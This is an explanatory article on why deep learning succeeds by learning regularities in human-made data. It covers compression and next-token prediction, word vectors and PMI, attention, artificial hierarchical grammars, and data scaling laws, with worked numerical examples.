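# Why deep learning works by finding patterns in human data, and where it may stall

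## What it means to learn patterns from human data

Deep learning is a way of building software by adjusting a program until it fits a large set of examples, instead of writing its rules by hand. The program is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The examples are mostly things that people have made, such as web pages, books, computer code and photographs. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained mostly by predicting what comes next in a text.

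A network cannot predict unfamiliar text well without learning some of the regularities that shaped it. These include spelling and grammar, facts about the world, habits of argument, and the usual layout of a proof or a computer program. Nobody labels these regularities in the data. The claim is that deep learning works because networks find them anyway, and that most of the abilities networks show later draw on these regularities.

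### An adjustable function

A network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple non-linear function. This function usually leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, which puts a kink in what would otherwise be a straight line. With enough kinks, a network can approximate very complicated surfaces by joining flat pieces together. In Freeborn's demonstration, a network with only 697 adjustable numbers, or parameters, learned from 262,144 sample points to reproduce a landscape with a hill, ripples and a crater.

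Gradient descent sets the network's parameters, which start out random. The computer runs the network on some examples, combines the errors into one number, called the loss, and uses calculus to work out how a tiny change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new examples.

A large network could in principle lower its loss by storing the examples, so researchers hold back some data and test the network on that. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly, which is possible only by memorising them. Networks of the same design did well on new examples after training on real labels. A network that can memorise its data can evidently still find something more general when the data contain it. Freeborn follows the philosopher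 Daniel Dennett in defining a real pattern as a description that is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance.

### From base model to chain of thought

Language models process text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) examined models whose tokens averaged four to five characters, and one model had a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. At each position in a text, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next, across a huge corpus. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but has had no practice in following instructions, so it may respond to a question with an answer, or it may produce ten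 more questions in the same style.

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of numbers that stands for that input inside the network. Representations are useful because other tasks can reuse them. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* describes a two-step recipe. Engineers first train a network on unlabelled data, for instance by having it fill in missing parts of images. They then use labelled data to fit a very simple classifier to the network's representations. Nearly all the work happens before anyone has specified the final task. The essay likens the network to a student who learns a skill through exercises and can then apply it elsewhere. The comparison is loose, and the essay acknowledges that the mathematics and code are nearly identical to those of ordinary model fitting. Still, it gives some idea of why practice at prediction could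 help with tasks that nobody had in mind.

Developers then train the base model further. Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model's own outputs, for example when an automatic checker accepts its answer to a maths problem. Many models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Since each new token depends on all the text so far, later steps can build on earlier ones. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and then trained it with many thousands of steps of RL.

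Accounts differ on what training after pretraining contributes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives pretraining a larger role, writing that it supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing most AI methods as ways of using a trained compressor, meaning a language model.

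### Why better prediction is better compression

Given the first three words of Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", the model assigns some probability p to the true next token, "chocolate". The loss on that token, in bits, is −log₂ p. This is about 10 bits when p is 1/1000, 2 bits when p is 1/4, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and zero when p is 1. The overall loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a text.

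Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of options. A loss of 2 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 2² = 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Published figures often use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, equals about 1.44 bits. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for a large open model on 925 stories from Reddit, which is about 3.7 bits, or a perplexity of roughly 13.

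A method called arithmetic coding can turn these bits into an actual file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains the procedure. The sender and receiver have the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first token, keeps the part that belongs to the token that occurs, and divides that part in the same way for each later token. A token with probability 1/4 followed by one with probability 1/2 leaves an interval 1/8 wide. Identifying that interval takes about 3 bits, 2 for the first token and 1 for the second. The receiver can compute the same divisions and so recovers the text exactly. For a text of any length, the file is at most 2 bits larger than the model's total loss.

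In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed news articles from 2026 with the open Qwen3 models. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard compression program zstd reduced the articles to 2.47, the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.80, and the largest tested to 0.60. The articles appeared about a year after the models did, so stored copies can't explain the result. The largest model still needed 1.87 bits per byte for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a largely invented language. That is about three times as many as for the articles, as one would expect if the savings come from the regularities of ordinary prose.

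But the receiver also needs the model, and models are enormous. When Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia with Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters, the result was 14 times the size of the original once they included the parameters. *tufazip* (He, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with a 4.33-megabyte model that keeps learning as it works through the file. The decoder repeats the same learning, so nobody has to send the finished parameters. This reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes, including the starting model and the decoder. So the regularities are really in the text, and a network can learn them efficiently enough to save space overall.

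*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a good compressor also gives a good predictor if the compressor preserves order, meaning that texts sorted alphabetically have codes that sort the same way. For other compressors this can fail. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe), then an efficient program can compress some data to the theoretical minimum even though every efficient next-token predictor does far worse on the same data. The result concerns specially constructed data and may have little bearing on English. But it means that data can contain a regularity that is easy to exploit in compression and that no efficient next-token predictor can fully use.

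### What no model can predict

A model's loss is the sum of the entropy of the data, which no predictor can remove, and an excess caused by the model's own errors, which training can reduce. For example, a model that predicts tosses of a fair coin cannot get its average loss below 1 bit per toss, however long it trains. For a long stream of text, the entropy per token or per character is called the entropy rate.

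Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy rate of English by having people guess the next letter of a text. Zhong and colleagues give his result as about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols (the letters and the space) were equally likely. On that estimate, roughly 80% of written English is redundant.

Nobody knows the entropy rate of most English prose, so we can't subtract it from a model's loss to find how much is left to learn. The loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy rate, and the bound keeps falling. Scheibner and colleagues measured how the loss per character falls as models get more of the preceding text. On general web pages it was still falling at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although on poetry it did seem to reach a plateau.

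One explanation that Scheibner and colleagues consider involves a latent variable, a hidden factor that shapes what one observes. If people keep coming into an office with wet umbrellas, the latent variable is the rain. Nobody inside can see it, but anyone who infers it can also predict wet shoes and late buses. In a text, the latent variable might be the topic, the writer's mood or the grammatical role of a word. A topic shared by a whole document would become clearer with every paragraph, which would improve prediction. But to fit the measurements, text on a known topic would have to be extremely predictable, at less than half a bit per character. Topic alone seems unlikely to make text that predictable, and direct links between distant passages may account for some of the improvement.

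### Several things called inference

Statisticians use "inference" to mean estimating something hidden from data, such as working out from people's umbrellas that it is raining. Engineers use it to mean running a finished model, so "at inference time" means "when the model is in use". Logicians use it to mean deriving a conclusion from premises. Arguments about whether language models "do inference" easily go wrong when these senses are confused, because any language model in use is doing inference in the engineers' sense.

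The important dispute is about explicit inference, which means deriving a conclusion by steps whose validity does not depend on how common the content is. For example, if every blick is a dax, and this is a blick, then this is a dax, even if the training data contains no facts about blicks. Similarly, long multiplication works equally well on 12 × 12 and on two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied.

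*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines amortised inference as using earlier solutions, or other computation done in advance, to solve later problems faster. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a machine over its years of use. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) contrasts it with iterative methods, which repeat the calculation for each data point. An amortised method instead trains a function that maps the data directly to the answer. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) compares a network trained this way to a compressed table of answers, but the network can also return an approximate answer for an input that was never in the table.

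Amortised inference can save a lot of computation. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained one network to estimate hidden variables across many different statistical models. Its answers were competitive with those of methods that solve each problem from scratch, with much less computation per problem, and an optional round of explicit correction could make them more accurate. But amortised inference comes with no guarantee, and the only reason to trust it is its record on problems like the ones it learned from. A language model seems to use amortised inference when it answers at once and something closer to explicit inference when it writes a chain of thought, although text can have the form of a derivation without being one.

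### Three questions, and three ways to stall

Researchers disagree about how a network identifies which parts of a long text are relevant to the next token when no one has marked them. They also disagree about whether learned patterns can replace explicit inference or only imitate it in familiar cases, and about where progress might stop. The last disagreement is especially muddled. In early 2025, for example, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reported growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", but such a wall could be any of three things.

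Loss might stop falling because the data run out, computing power becomes too expensive, or models get close to the entropy rate. Developers can check directly whether this is happening, and at OpenAI it is not. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

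Loss might also keep falling without models getting better at anything people want, perhaps because the remaining gains in prediction lie in trivia. Loss and ability have tended to improve together, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports a close correlation between how well models compress text and how well they score on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But ability can also improve with little change in loss, which is the reverse of such a stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to later stages of training.

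The remaining possibility is that models keep improving, but only on the kinds of problem that people have already written about. They would still fail at problems that are out of distribution, meaning different in kind from the examples they learned from. Developers would see little sign of this in the loss curve, since they usually measure loss on text much like the text they trained on.

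## Theory: how word statistics reveal hidden structure

A language model has to learn from text alone which earlier words matter for predicting the next one. Text shows which words occur near which others, and how often. Theorists can now explain fairly precisely how a network could use these counts to infer hidden structure such as topics and grammatical roles, but only for artificial languages much simpler than English.

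### Scoring words that occur together

In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. To use it, we need a measure of how strongly two words go together. Raw counts won't do, because "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

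PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Suppose a small corpus contains 10,000 pairs of neighbouring words. "Doctor" is in 100 of them, "hospital" is in 50, and 10 contain both. If the words were unrelated, we would expect them together in 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 pairs. They occur together 20 times as often, so their PMI is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

A model's loss is measured in these same bits. "Hospital" occurs in 0.5% of all pairs, so predicting it without any context gives a loss of about 7.6 bits. It occurs in 10% of the pairs that contain "doctor", so predicting it from "doctor" gives a loss of only 3.3 bits. Learning this association therefore lowers a model's loss by 4.3 bits each time "hospital" appears beside "doctor".

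PMI scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every possible neighbour. The row for "nurse" will look much like the row for "doctor", even if the two words never occur side by side, because both tend to appear near "hospital", "patient" and "ward". Comparing rows is a way to find words with related meanings without a dictionary.

### Word vectors as a compressed table

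Such a table is enormous and mostly empty. Around 2013, many researchers switched to word2vec, a program that trains a simple neural model to give each word a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers). The vectors worked well, but it was unclear why. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that word2vec's main training method was approximating the PMI table.

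Word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its use as a neighbour. To score a pair, the program takes the dot product of the word's own vector and the other word's neighbour vector, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts the dot product into a probability that the pair came from real text. For every real pair, training adds k fake pairs, each with a randomly drawn neighbour, and adjusts the vectors to tell real pairs from fake ones.

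With k = 1 and the same 10,000 pairs, "doctor" and "hospital" occur together 10 times in the real pairs and an average of 0.5 times in the fake ones. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 10/10.5, or about 95%. The dot product that gives this estimate is the natural logarithm of 10/0.5, about 3.0, which is again the PMI, in nats instead of bits. For any k, the ideal dot product is the PMI minus log k.

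This is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell, and in practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words from 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so the full table would have about 36 billion cells. Two vectors of 500 numbers for each word come to about 190 million numbers. That is too few to store each cell separately, so the vectors have to capture patterns that the rows share.

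A closer fit to the table did not always give better vectors. A standard method from linear algebra sometimes came closer to word2vec's training target than word2vec did, yet word2vec's vectors did better on analogy questions. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec benefits from giving more weight to frequent pairs. So we know from the match with PMI what word2vec approximates, but not why some approximations are more useful than others.

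*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) describes word vectors as static, with a single vector per word. This is a weakness because the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds a mortgage get the same vector. Later models such as BERT usually give a word different vectors in different contexts. To do this, a model needs a way to decide which parts of the context are relevant.

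### A definition of relevance

Averaging the PMI over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, gives the mutual information I(X; Y), the number of bits of information that X provides about Y. The information bottleneck, a framework that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, uses mutual information to define relevance formally. The relevant information in X is whatever information it provides about a chosen target Y. For a language model, X is the text so far and Y is the next token.

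For example, let X be one of four equally likely words: "doctor", "nurse", "sailor" or "captain". Let Y be "hospital" after either of the first two and "ship" after either of the others. Knowing X takes 2 bits, but only 1 of them helps to predict Y. A representation T that records only "medical" or "nautical" keeps the useful bit and drops the other. In general, the bottleneck method looks for the T that minimises

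I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much a bit of relevant information is worth compared with the cost of storing a bit.

Researchers have disagreed about whether deep networks discard irrelevant information automatically. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that training has an early phase in which a network fits the data and a long later phase in which it compresses, discarding irrelevant information. Andrew Saxe and colleagues soon found that the compression phase depended on which non-linear function the network used, and was generally missing with the common one that turns negative numbers into zero. Networks that did not compress could still do well on new examples.

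The measurement is also a problem, because a trained network normally gives the same representation every time for the same input. Unless two inputs produce exactly the same numbers, the representation still identifies the input, so strictly speaking the network has discarded nothing. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) therefore call measures based on mutual information ill-defined for such networks. They instead measure whether a representation changes when they swap parts of the input that should be interchangeable. The bottleneck is still a good definition of what a predictor should keep, but the claim that ordinary training reaches the ideal trade-off looks weak.

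### One attention step

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It picks out relevant tokens using an operation called attention. Suppose a model has to continue "The doctor folded her umbrella and walked to the". At the final "the", the model computes a query, a vector that works roughly like a search request. At each token, it also computes a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, which holds what that token will contribute. The model computes all three by multiplying the token's current representation by learned tables of weights.

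Let the query be (2, 1), and consider just three of the earlier tokens:

| Earlier token | Key | Score (query · key) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.844 | (4, 0) |
| umbrella | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 2) |
| and | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.042 | (1, 1) |

Each score is a dot product, so "doctor" gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. (Real models also divide the scores by the square root of the key's length to keep them from getting too large.) An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 23.8. The output is the weighted sum of the values, about (3.4, 0.3). The final "the" now carries information mostly about the doctor, and later layers can use it to make "hospital" more likely.

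Gradient descent adjusts the weight tables along with the model's other parameters. The adjustment raises the score for "doctor" if its value would have helped predict the true next token more than the current mixture did, and lowers the score if it would have helped less. Relevance here means usefulness for prediction, averaged over a huge number of examples.

A real transformer does many of these calculations in parallel, follows them with the ordinary network layers described earlier, and repeats the whole block dozens of times. The repetition matters because the useful word can be hard to find. In "The keys to the old cabinet by the window", the next word should be "are", to agree with "keys", even though the two nearest nouns are singular. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses this kind of agreement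 to show how nearby cues can mislead. To find the right noun, a model needs some information about how the words group into phrases, which are hidden variables because they aren't marked in the text.

### A grammar with interchangeable parts

In general, the number of examples needed to learn a function becomes impractically large as the input gets longer. Cagnetta and colleagues illustrate this with ImageNet, a standard collection of about 10 million images whose effective dimension is around 50. Learning an arbitrary function of 50 variables would take about e⁵⁰ examples, which is more than 10²⁰. Networks manage with 10 million, so the functions they learn can't be arbitrary. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers Batterman and Woodward argue that the guarantees of classical learning theory are pessimistic because they allow for any kind of data, including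 the least helpful, whereas real images have special statistical structure. This fits the experiment with random labels, in which networks could only memorise because there was no structure to find.

Cagnetta and colleagues invented the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar with L levels, to study what kind of structure helps. A label at the top expands into a string of s hidden symbols, each of these expands into s symbols on the level below, and so on down to the visible letters. Every symbol has m possible expansions, chosen at random when the grammar is set up, and no two symbols share an expansion. The m expansions of a symbol are synonyms, because replacing one with another changes the visible letters but nothing higher up.

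Here is a small example with two levels. The label P expands into AB or AC, and the label Q into AA or BC. The hidden symbol A appears in the text as "xy" or "zx", B appears as "yy" or "xz", and C has two other spellings. A learner gets only four-letter strings and their labels, such as "xyxz, P" and "yyzz, Q", and has to infer the hidden symbols and the rules. If all the choices are equally likely, two thirds of the strings that begin with "xy" have the label P, as do two thirds of those that begin with "zx". Strings that begin with "yy" or "xz" always have the label Q.

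The learner can therefore group "xy" with "zx" and "yy" with "xz", because the members of each group predict the same thing. It has then recovered A and B without observing them. It can replace each pair of letters with the name of its group, which turns four letters into two symbols, and work out the next level in the same way. This applies the distributional hypothesis to short strings instead of words, with the label in place of the neighbouring word.

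### Why depth helps

A deep network can do this regrouping one layer at a time, so each layer only has to process short strings, whereas a shallow network has to get from the letters to the label in one step. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that a deep network needs about m^L examples multiplied by the number of labels. Their experiments suggest that a shallow network needs a sizeable share of all the strings that exist, which is on the order of m^(s^L) examples.

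With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, the visible strings have eight letters. Ignoring constants, the deep network's figure is 4³ = 64 and the shallow network's is 4⁸ = 65,536. With four labels, the deep network's figure becomes 256. Adding one more level raises it to about a thousand and the shallow network's to more than four billion.

The figure of 256 is the number of examples at which a pattern in the counts starts to stand out from noise. In this grammar, 64 routes lead from a given label down to a pair of letters in a given position. They end at 16 different pairs, so each pair has 4 routes on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number typically differs from the average by about √4 = 2, or half of it, and a learner can use this unevenness to tell groups of synonyms apart. But the learner sees only a sample of strings. With 256 examples, each of the 64 combinations of a label and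 a pair appears about 4 times, so sampling chance also shifts the counts by about half. With fewer examples, this noise hides the pattern.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small table of weights to every stretch of the input, on grammars of many sizes. Test error fell sharply near the number of examples the theory predicts. At the same point, the networks' representations stopped changing when the experimenters swapped one synonym for another. Deep networks set up so that their internal features barely change during training did not get this benefit, so having many layers is not enough on its own.

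There is less evidence on shallow networks. Cagnetta and colleagues tested them only on grammars with two levels and strings of four letters, so the claim that shallow networks need exponentially more data on deeper grammars is an extrapolation. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove that a deep convolutional network can learn these grammars from roughly m^L examples, under fairly mild conditions on the rules, but nobody has yet proved that shallow networks must do worse.

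The proof follows the regrouping idea closely. The bottom layer trains first, to predict the label from one short string of letters. It cannot do this well, but it learns how likely each label is given that string. Since synonyms give the same probabilities, the probabilities can stand in for the hidden symbol. The next layer takes them as its input, and the process repeats at each layer above. This is easier than real training because the proof assumes that the network knows in advance how many letters belong in each group and that its layers train one after another, whereas engineers normally train all the layers at once.

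A separate question is how many layers a transformer needs to represent a grammar, whether or not training would find the right weights. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) gives a construction in which the number of layers grows with the depth of the grammar. In an earlier construction, the number of layers grew with the length of the sentence, which can be exponentially larger than the depth. The newer result makes it more plausible that a model with a few dozen layers can handle long documents.

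### Learning without labels

Pretraining has no labels like P and Q, but any other token in the text can serve the same purpose, since synonyms also predict the same surroundings. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) analyzed a network that has to predict the last token of a sentence generated by such a grammar. Two tokens that come from the same low-level symbol are strongly correlated. The correlation weakens with every extra rule that separates them in the tree, so the deepest symbols produce only weak correlations between tokens that are far apart.

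In a small training set, sampling noise hides the faint correlations between distant tokens, so a model trained on it behaves as though it could use only nearby ones. More data makes longer correlations detectable, and these reveal deeper symbols. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on larger and larger sets, the loss fell in steps, at about the dataset sizes they had calculated.

However, learning does not always go in steps. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) varied how sparse the rules were in a related family of two-level grammars. Transformers learned dense grammars one level at a time. The time to learn from a token's immediate sibling grew in proportion to the number of symbols, while the time to use the whole context grew with the cube of that number. With sparse grammars, the loss fell in a single step.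 A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't learning a hierarchy.

### When the shape of the tree varies

Grammars in the random hierarchy model split every symbol into the same number of parts, so the learner never has to work out where a phrase begins or ends. Real sentences are harder because a reader of "The complex houses married soldiers", for example, may first take "the complex houses" as a phrase and then have to start again. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, cite a sentence of this kind and study grammars with the same problem. Each symbol can expand into two or three parts, so "abc" might be one unit, or the unit "ab" followed by the start of another.

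Their solution is an algorithm that measures how strongly each pair and each triple of adjacent symbols predicts the label. With a large vocabulary, genuine pairs stand out from accidental ones. Genuine triples are harder to identify because many triples contain a genuine pair, so the algorithm first subtracts the contribution of the pairs. It then replaces the genuine pairs and triples with hidden symbols and moves up a level. Parley and colleagues prove that this recovers the rules when the vocabulary is large enough. It is only a conjecture that real networks do something similar, but the number of examples that convolutional networks and transformers needed grew as the algorithm predicts.

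Parley then looked inside transformers as they learned to complete sentences from a grammar of this type. The best possible method works up from the tokens to find every possible phrase, then back down, using the wider context to rule out the false ones. Early in training, the transformers used only the last few tokens. Later, the first half of the layers built up the hidden symbols, with the most abstract ones available around the middle, and the second half gradually refined the prediction.

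Memorising sentences could not explain this. The test used sentences in which every symbol split into three, and the grammar can generate around 10¹⁶ sentences with that tree shape. Only about one training sentence in 8,000 had it. The transformer's depth also mattered. The grammar had three levels, and Parley could not get a three-layer transformer to reach the best possible loss, even with wider layers and very long training. Four layers may be the minimum. Six trained more reliably, and twelve did no better than six.

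### Predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens

Large language models train on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, 2026). This is more than 100,000 times what a child encounters before reaching adult competence. One possible reason models need so much more data is that tokens are a poor training target. A symbol high in the tree affects any single token only through a long chain of random choices, and each link multiplies the data needed by m. Learning the whole hierarchy from tokens takes about v × m^(L+1) sentences, where v is the number of symbols at each level.

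A network can instead predict its own latent variables. Once it has found the lowest hidden symbols, it uses them as both input and target to find the symbols one level up. The distance between input and target is then the same on every level, so every level is as easy to learn as the lowest. Korchinski and colleagues prove that a clustering algorithm of this kind needs about v × m³ sentences, however many levels the grammar has. With v = 16 and m = 4, a grammar with four levels needs about 16,000 sentences by token prediction and 1,000 by latent prediction. With eight levels, token prediction needs more than four million, while latent prediction still needs 1,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

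An existing method, data2vec, seems to get the same benefit. It trains a network that gets only part of the input to predict the internal representations of a second network, a slowly updated copy of the first that gets the whole input. In experiments on these grammars, data2vec needed an amount of data that grew roughly as m³. Transformers of the same size that predicted hidden tokens needed far more as the grammar became deeper. But the explanation for data2vec relies on assumptions about what gradient descent learns, and Korchinski and colleagues do not show that the method also needs less data on real text. They suggest comparing the two approaches directly on the same network. If human text is running short, a large reduction in the data needed in that comparison would matter a great deal.

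### How far real language resembles these grammars

These grammars are much tidier than any human language. Cagnetta and Wyart point out that natural languages break two of their main assumptions: that all the expansions of a symbol are equally likely, and that no string can come from two different symbols. Korchinski and colleagues add that their grammar has no recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same type, as in "the friend of the owner of the house". It also has no context-dependent rules. Even the grammars with varying trees have the same number of levels above every token. The strings these grammars produce also don't describe anything, whereas English is predictable in good part because it describes a world with doctors and hospitals in it.

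So we can't use the formulas to calculate how much text a model needs to learn English, since nobody knows what m or L would be. Cagnetta and colleagues do make a rough estimate for CIFAR-10, a small collection of images in ten classes. Taking L = 3 and m between 5 and 15, they get between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is about what modern networks need. The match is encouraging, but they chose m and L because the values seemed reasonable, and the range is wide.

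Tests of the general mechanism are more convincing. Cagnetta and Wyart predicted that a model restricted to a short context would stop benefiting from more data at a point that could be estimated from the correlations between tokens. Transformers trained on Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia behaved this way. This supports the link between data, correlations and usable context in real text, but it doesn't show that the models had built trees of hidden symbols, because other kinds of structure also produce correlations that fade with distance.

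Multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation most similarly in their middle layers. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, explain this with pairs of artificial languages that share their upper rules and differ in the lower ones. The middle layers hold the shared upper symbols, while the layers near the input and output handle the words of a particular language. Doshi and colleagues also used the theory to predict that representations would be more alike across languages after subtracting from each layer whatever a linear formula can predict from the layer before. They confirmed this in language models trained on real text. This is probably the best evidence so far that the artificial grammars capture something about actual models, because they made the prediction before anyone had checked it.

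Images also have layered structure. Batterman and Woodward describe a study of photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The distribution of contrast stayed the same when the researchers averaged the pixels into larger and larger blocks. Turning every pixel pure black or white hardly changed how the correlations depended on scale. Such robust statistics give a network something to learn at every scale, although they are little evidence about language.

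A more serious objection is that a network may not learn the hierarchical explanation even when one fits the data. Cagnetta and Wyart mention earlier experiments in which the training data fitted both a grammar with a tree and a simpler rule without one. Neither transformers nor an older type of network consistently learned the tree. This can't easily happen in the random hierarchy model, because no simpler rule predicts as well. Real text often allows shortcuts, and a model that uses one may seem to work until it processes a sentence where the shortcut and the grammar give different answers.

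The method also depends on the parts of a text giving some hint about the whole. Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of their grammar in which no short string made any label more likely than another. The rules were no more complicated and the networks had as many layers as before, but the networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. A familiar puzzle of this type is whether a long row of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, because no digit on its own gives a clue to the answer.

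Learning becomes much easier if the data also include the intermediate results. Ren and colleagues note that a learner who can observe the hidden symbols can read off the rules directly. People often supply similar information when they write out a proof, show the steps of a sum, or explain why a program failed. Writing a running count of the ones beside each digit turns the puzzle about even numbers into a series of easy predictions.

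## Theory: how much prediction more data buys

Researchers train many models on different amounts of English text and plot the loss to see how much the predictions improve with more data. The loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. For several years nobody could explain the curve's slope, but a theory from 2026 derives it from measurements of the text itself.

### The first scaling laws

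Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When the amount of data D was the bottleneck, the loss L followed a power law:

L = (D_c / D)^0.095

where D_c is a constant. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Here, doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6%, whether the starting point is one billion tokens or ten billion.

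If this trend continued forever, the loss would approach zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out and found that their scaling laws for data and computing power contradicted each other when extended far enough. They conjectured that transformers would reach their best performance around the point where the two curves crossed, at roughly 1.7 nats per token and 10¹² tokens of data, give or take a factor of ten. Current models train on 10 to 100 times that many tokens, and at OpenAI the loss is still falling.

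Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor to the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters. The first term estimates the entropy of the text. The second is the cost of having a model of limited size, and the third is the cost of training it on limited data.

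The formula suggested that developers were building models too large for their data. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the formula, its limited size added 0.05 nats per token to its prediction error, and its limited data added 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives 0.08 and 0.16, a smaller total, and in tests Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection.

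It is hard to tell from such fits how much is left to learn. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed most of the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit has a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. It puts Chinchilla 0.16 nats above the floor, compared with 0.25 on the original fit, so the apparent room for improvement is about a third smaller.

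Leaving out the floor altogether matters even more. Suppose the floor is 2 nats, and ten times as much data reduces the loss from 3 to 2.5. The total loss falls by a sixth, which gives an exponent of 0.08, but the excess loss above the floor halves, which gives 0.30. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that omitting the floor can make a fitted exponent less than half of what it should be. This probably explains much of the gap between the exponents of 2020 and 2022.

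### Deriving the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of a text. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model gets more context. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, and H_∞ the value it approaches with unlimited context. The assumption is that the difference shrinks as a power law:

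H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

If γ is 0.325, doubling the context removes about 20% of the uncertainty that more context could still remove.

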